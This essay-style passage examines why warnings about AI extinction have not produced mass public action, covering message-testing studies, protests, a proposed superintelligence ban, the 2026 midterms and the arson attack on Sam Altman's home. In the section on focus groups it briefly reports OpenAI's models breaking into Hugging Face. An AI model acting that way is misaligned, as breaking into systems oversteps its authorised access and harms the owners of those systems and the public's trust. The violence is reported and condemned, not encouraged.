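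Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction haven't produced a mass movement. They think the danger is real and are trying to find messages that would get the public to demand regulation. They borrowed the explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

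One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to the beliefs that give their lives meaning. In a 1989 experiment, American judges who had just answered questions about their own deaths set bail for a prostitution charge at $455 on average, compared with $50 for other judges. But 21 laboratories tried to replicate another of the theory's classic experiments with more than 2,000 participants and found essentially no effect. The theory also fits the polls badly, because people in a five-country survey cited by Trippenbach and colleagues ranked war well above AI as a problem, even though war reminds people of death at least as much.

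People also underestimate exponential growth. If a patch of water lilies doubles every day and covers a pond on day 30, it covers only 3% of the pond on day 25, when few people would see any need to hurry. Psychologists have found this bias repeatedly since the 1970s, even in highly educated people. It could explain why some readers find the scenario in *AI 2027* unrealistic. It is less useful for explaining the gap in the poll, because those voters already thought extinction was likely, though it might explain why they didn't think it was urgent. This explanation also assumes that AI will improve exponentially, which critics such as Nathan Lambert doubt.

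A third explanation is that nobody has any personal experience of an AI takeover. The research behind this began with a 1977 experiment in which people remembered adjectives better if they had been asked whether the words described them. Remembering adjectives is very different from writing to a senator, but some evidence is closer to the subject. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. They rose in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. Jain reports that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. This is the best supported of the explanations, although searches are a poor measure of what people will do.

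Finally, people may do nothing because they think nothing they do will matter. Participants in the five-country survey described AI as something that happens to them. Feeling powerless is a sensible reason not to protest, but it doesn't explain why they rank AI so low. Hardly anyone can influence food prices either, yet voters regularly rank them near the top.

New Humanist adds that, even without psychological bias, it is hard to mobilize people against a machine that might do enormous good, such as curing a relative's cancer, a problem that campaigners against nuclear war never had.

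### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages directly, in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They used 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

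Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often picked inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive, and extinction came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, extinction was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

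Forcing people to choose shows clearly which messages they prefer, but the scores are only relative. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded someone to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One strange line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and a bad line about extinction could have done the same to the extinction theme.

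The test also didn't require participants to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which won the test, might therefore lead more people to take classes than to sign petitions.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children, then push for laws that would also reduce the risk of extinction. For instance, a scandal over chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory safety tests and outside audits, which could later catch more dangerous systems. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, since present harms would draw attention to extinction. They admit the strategy might not work, because a government could put an age limit on chatbots and do nothing more. Some people who joined a campaign to protect their jobs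 might also object if they learned that its organisers had a different danger in mind.

### A real incident persuades better than a chief executive

Other research suggests that warnings of catastrophe can persuade people if they come with an explanation or an example. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants spent about three minutes reading one article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. People often report alarm right after reading an alarming article, and Wilson's figures don't show whether participants acted on their concern or still felt it a month later.

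*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, the details of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face became public, and the firm replaced the argument about the three executives with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and what had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

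The firm was looking for a message that would build support for regulation, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the break-in may not fully explain the result. Focus groups are also too small to measure public opinion. Still, the result fits the idea that people need something concrete. It also fits an exception that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though no such war had ever happened. The researchers think this was because viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities themselves.

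Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it tested, including a compulsory "kill switch" and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the votes a politician wins by promising to regulate AI don't necessarily come from people who fear extinction.

### Did September 2026 prove them wrong?

Ten months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that warnings of extinction had failed to engage the public, and that most people would probably dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Coxon's message was just as stark, but people shared it widely and senators of both parties took it up.

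That is hard to reconcile with the claim that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. But the paper accepted that a bold message could catch people's attention, and argued that this attention wouldn't lead to action. Holding a view takes no effort, and the polls that followed mostly asked people how worried they were. Showing that the paper was wrong about action would require evidence that many more people joined campaigns, wrote to their representatives or ranked AI among their top issues, and were still doing so months later.

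The Hugging Face break-in may have helped people believe Coxon, as it helped the focus groups. If so, the events of September support the paper's advice to be concrete, even though Coxon did not follow its advice to talk about something else.

### Petitions and pavements

The most common way to act on the fear is to sign a public statement or letter. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, far more than had signed the 2023 pause letter. Protests have been far smaller. In late 2025, New Humanist found only "a few small pavement protests" about superintelligence and called the movement almost monastic. By comparison, about a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

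The two best-known protest groups are PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) mentions a recent PauseAI demonstration on Capitol Hill. Protesters have also acted alone. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop.

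### A bill to ban it

The most direct response in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders had announced his plans the week before Coxon's post, which gave him a much larger audience.

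In November, the libertarian magazine Reason said in a headline that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". If a law bans only superintelligence, prosecutors can't act until somebody has built it, which may be too late. If it bans the steps toward superintelligence, it may cover systems that people already use safely at work. Casar seems to have seen this problem, because in November he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

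New Humanist worries more broadly about laws that frightened people pass. It warns that "panics fade, but laws linger", and that people who believe everyone is about to die may treat public debate, court review and expiry dates as dispensable. It would like emergency laws to lapse unless legislators renew them. This is good advice, and someone who fears extinction could accept most of it, though they could also point out that extinction, unlike a bad law, can't be reversed.

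### What did voters do?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a newly prominent issue. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

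Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well. These results may be weak evidence of voters' views, since a campaign group can do well by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. But politicians notice such results whatever caused them, and Transformer thinks strong AI laws have become much more likely, though they would still need President Trump's signature.

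Two months after Coxon's warning, candidates of both parties mostly talked about issues other than extinction, such as job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres. Two of these themes did best in the message tests. The candidates may have misjudged what voters cared about, but because they needed votes, they had more reason than most people to find out.

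### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit bottle of fuel at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, identifies the man as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The statement alleges that he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. When police arrested him, he had kerosene, a lighter, incendiary devices and a document.

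The document is the best evidence of a motive. According to Villalobos, its first part said that the writer had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent executives, board members and investors at AI companies. The second part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

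The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces federal charges over the explosives and state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his lawyer called the case "a property crime at best". The lawyer later said the man had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

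Psychosis and fear of extinction can both help explain the same behavior. An illness can make someone act on a belief that millions of other people hold peacefully, and it can also center on whatever belief the person happens to encounter.

Moreno-Gama had spent time among people who discuss AI risk. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reported that he mentioned "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that, according to PauseAI, none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous".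 PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack.

There was other violence connected with AI that month. Days before the fire, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, although the police gave no motive. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also hit Altman's home days after the fire.

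### Was the rhetoric to blame?

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that people who warn of extinction have built a movement with "a structural incentive to commit political violence". By its reasoning, if a company is about to kill everyone, almost anything that stops it seems justified, and it is hard to explain why believers should only write articles. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen went further and said that people who preach an "apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for what their followers do.

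*You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accuses critics of a double standard. It points out that they have long taunted people who fear extinction by saying that if they meant it, they would be bombing AI companies, and that some now blame them because somebody tried. It says the people worried about extinction have been solidly against such violence. Even the airstrikes that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed would be carried out by governments enforcing a ban, much as governments use force to enforce other laws.

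In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, explains why people who believe AI will wipe out humanity write articles instead of turning to violence. He says violence is ineffective and that nothing hurts a cause more. If Altman had died, OpenAI would have appointed somebody else, its rivals would have carried on, and politicians would have found it much harder to side with people who fear AI. This argument alone might not deter someone who thought a particular attack would work, so Mowshowitz adds that violence would be immoral even if it were effective.

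If the document is genuine, the critics are probably right that the warnings influenced this attack. A man who had never heard that AI might cause extinction wouldn't have written about it, although he might have attacked someone else for another reason. But tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to end humanity, and hardly any of them have hurt anyone. Even if only one person in ten million is dangerous, a warning that reaches enough people will eventually reach one who is. The same is true of warnings about abortion, vaccines or data centres, and few people would want to ban them all.

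Andreessen's legal claim is much weaker than his moral one. Under a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, Americans are generally free to advocate violence unless they intend to cause immediate lawless action and are likely to succeed. Publishing a probability of extinction does not come close to meeting that standard.

The attack also has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. If they are true, people need to hear them, including those who might react badly to them. But writers can describe a danger without calling named executives murderers, and when they call for force, they can specify who should use it and under what law. In the post where he called the fear justified, Altman asked everyone to "try to have fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".
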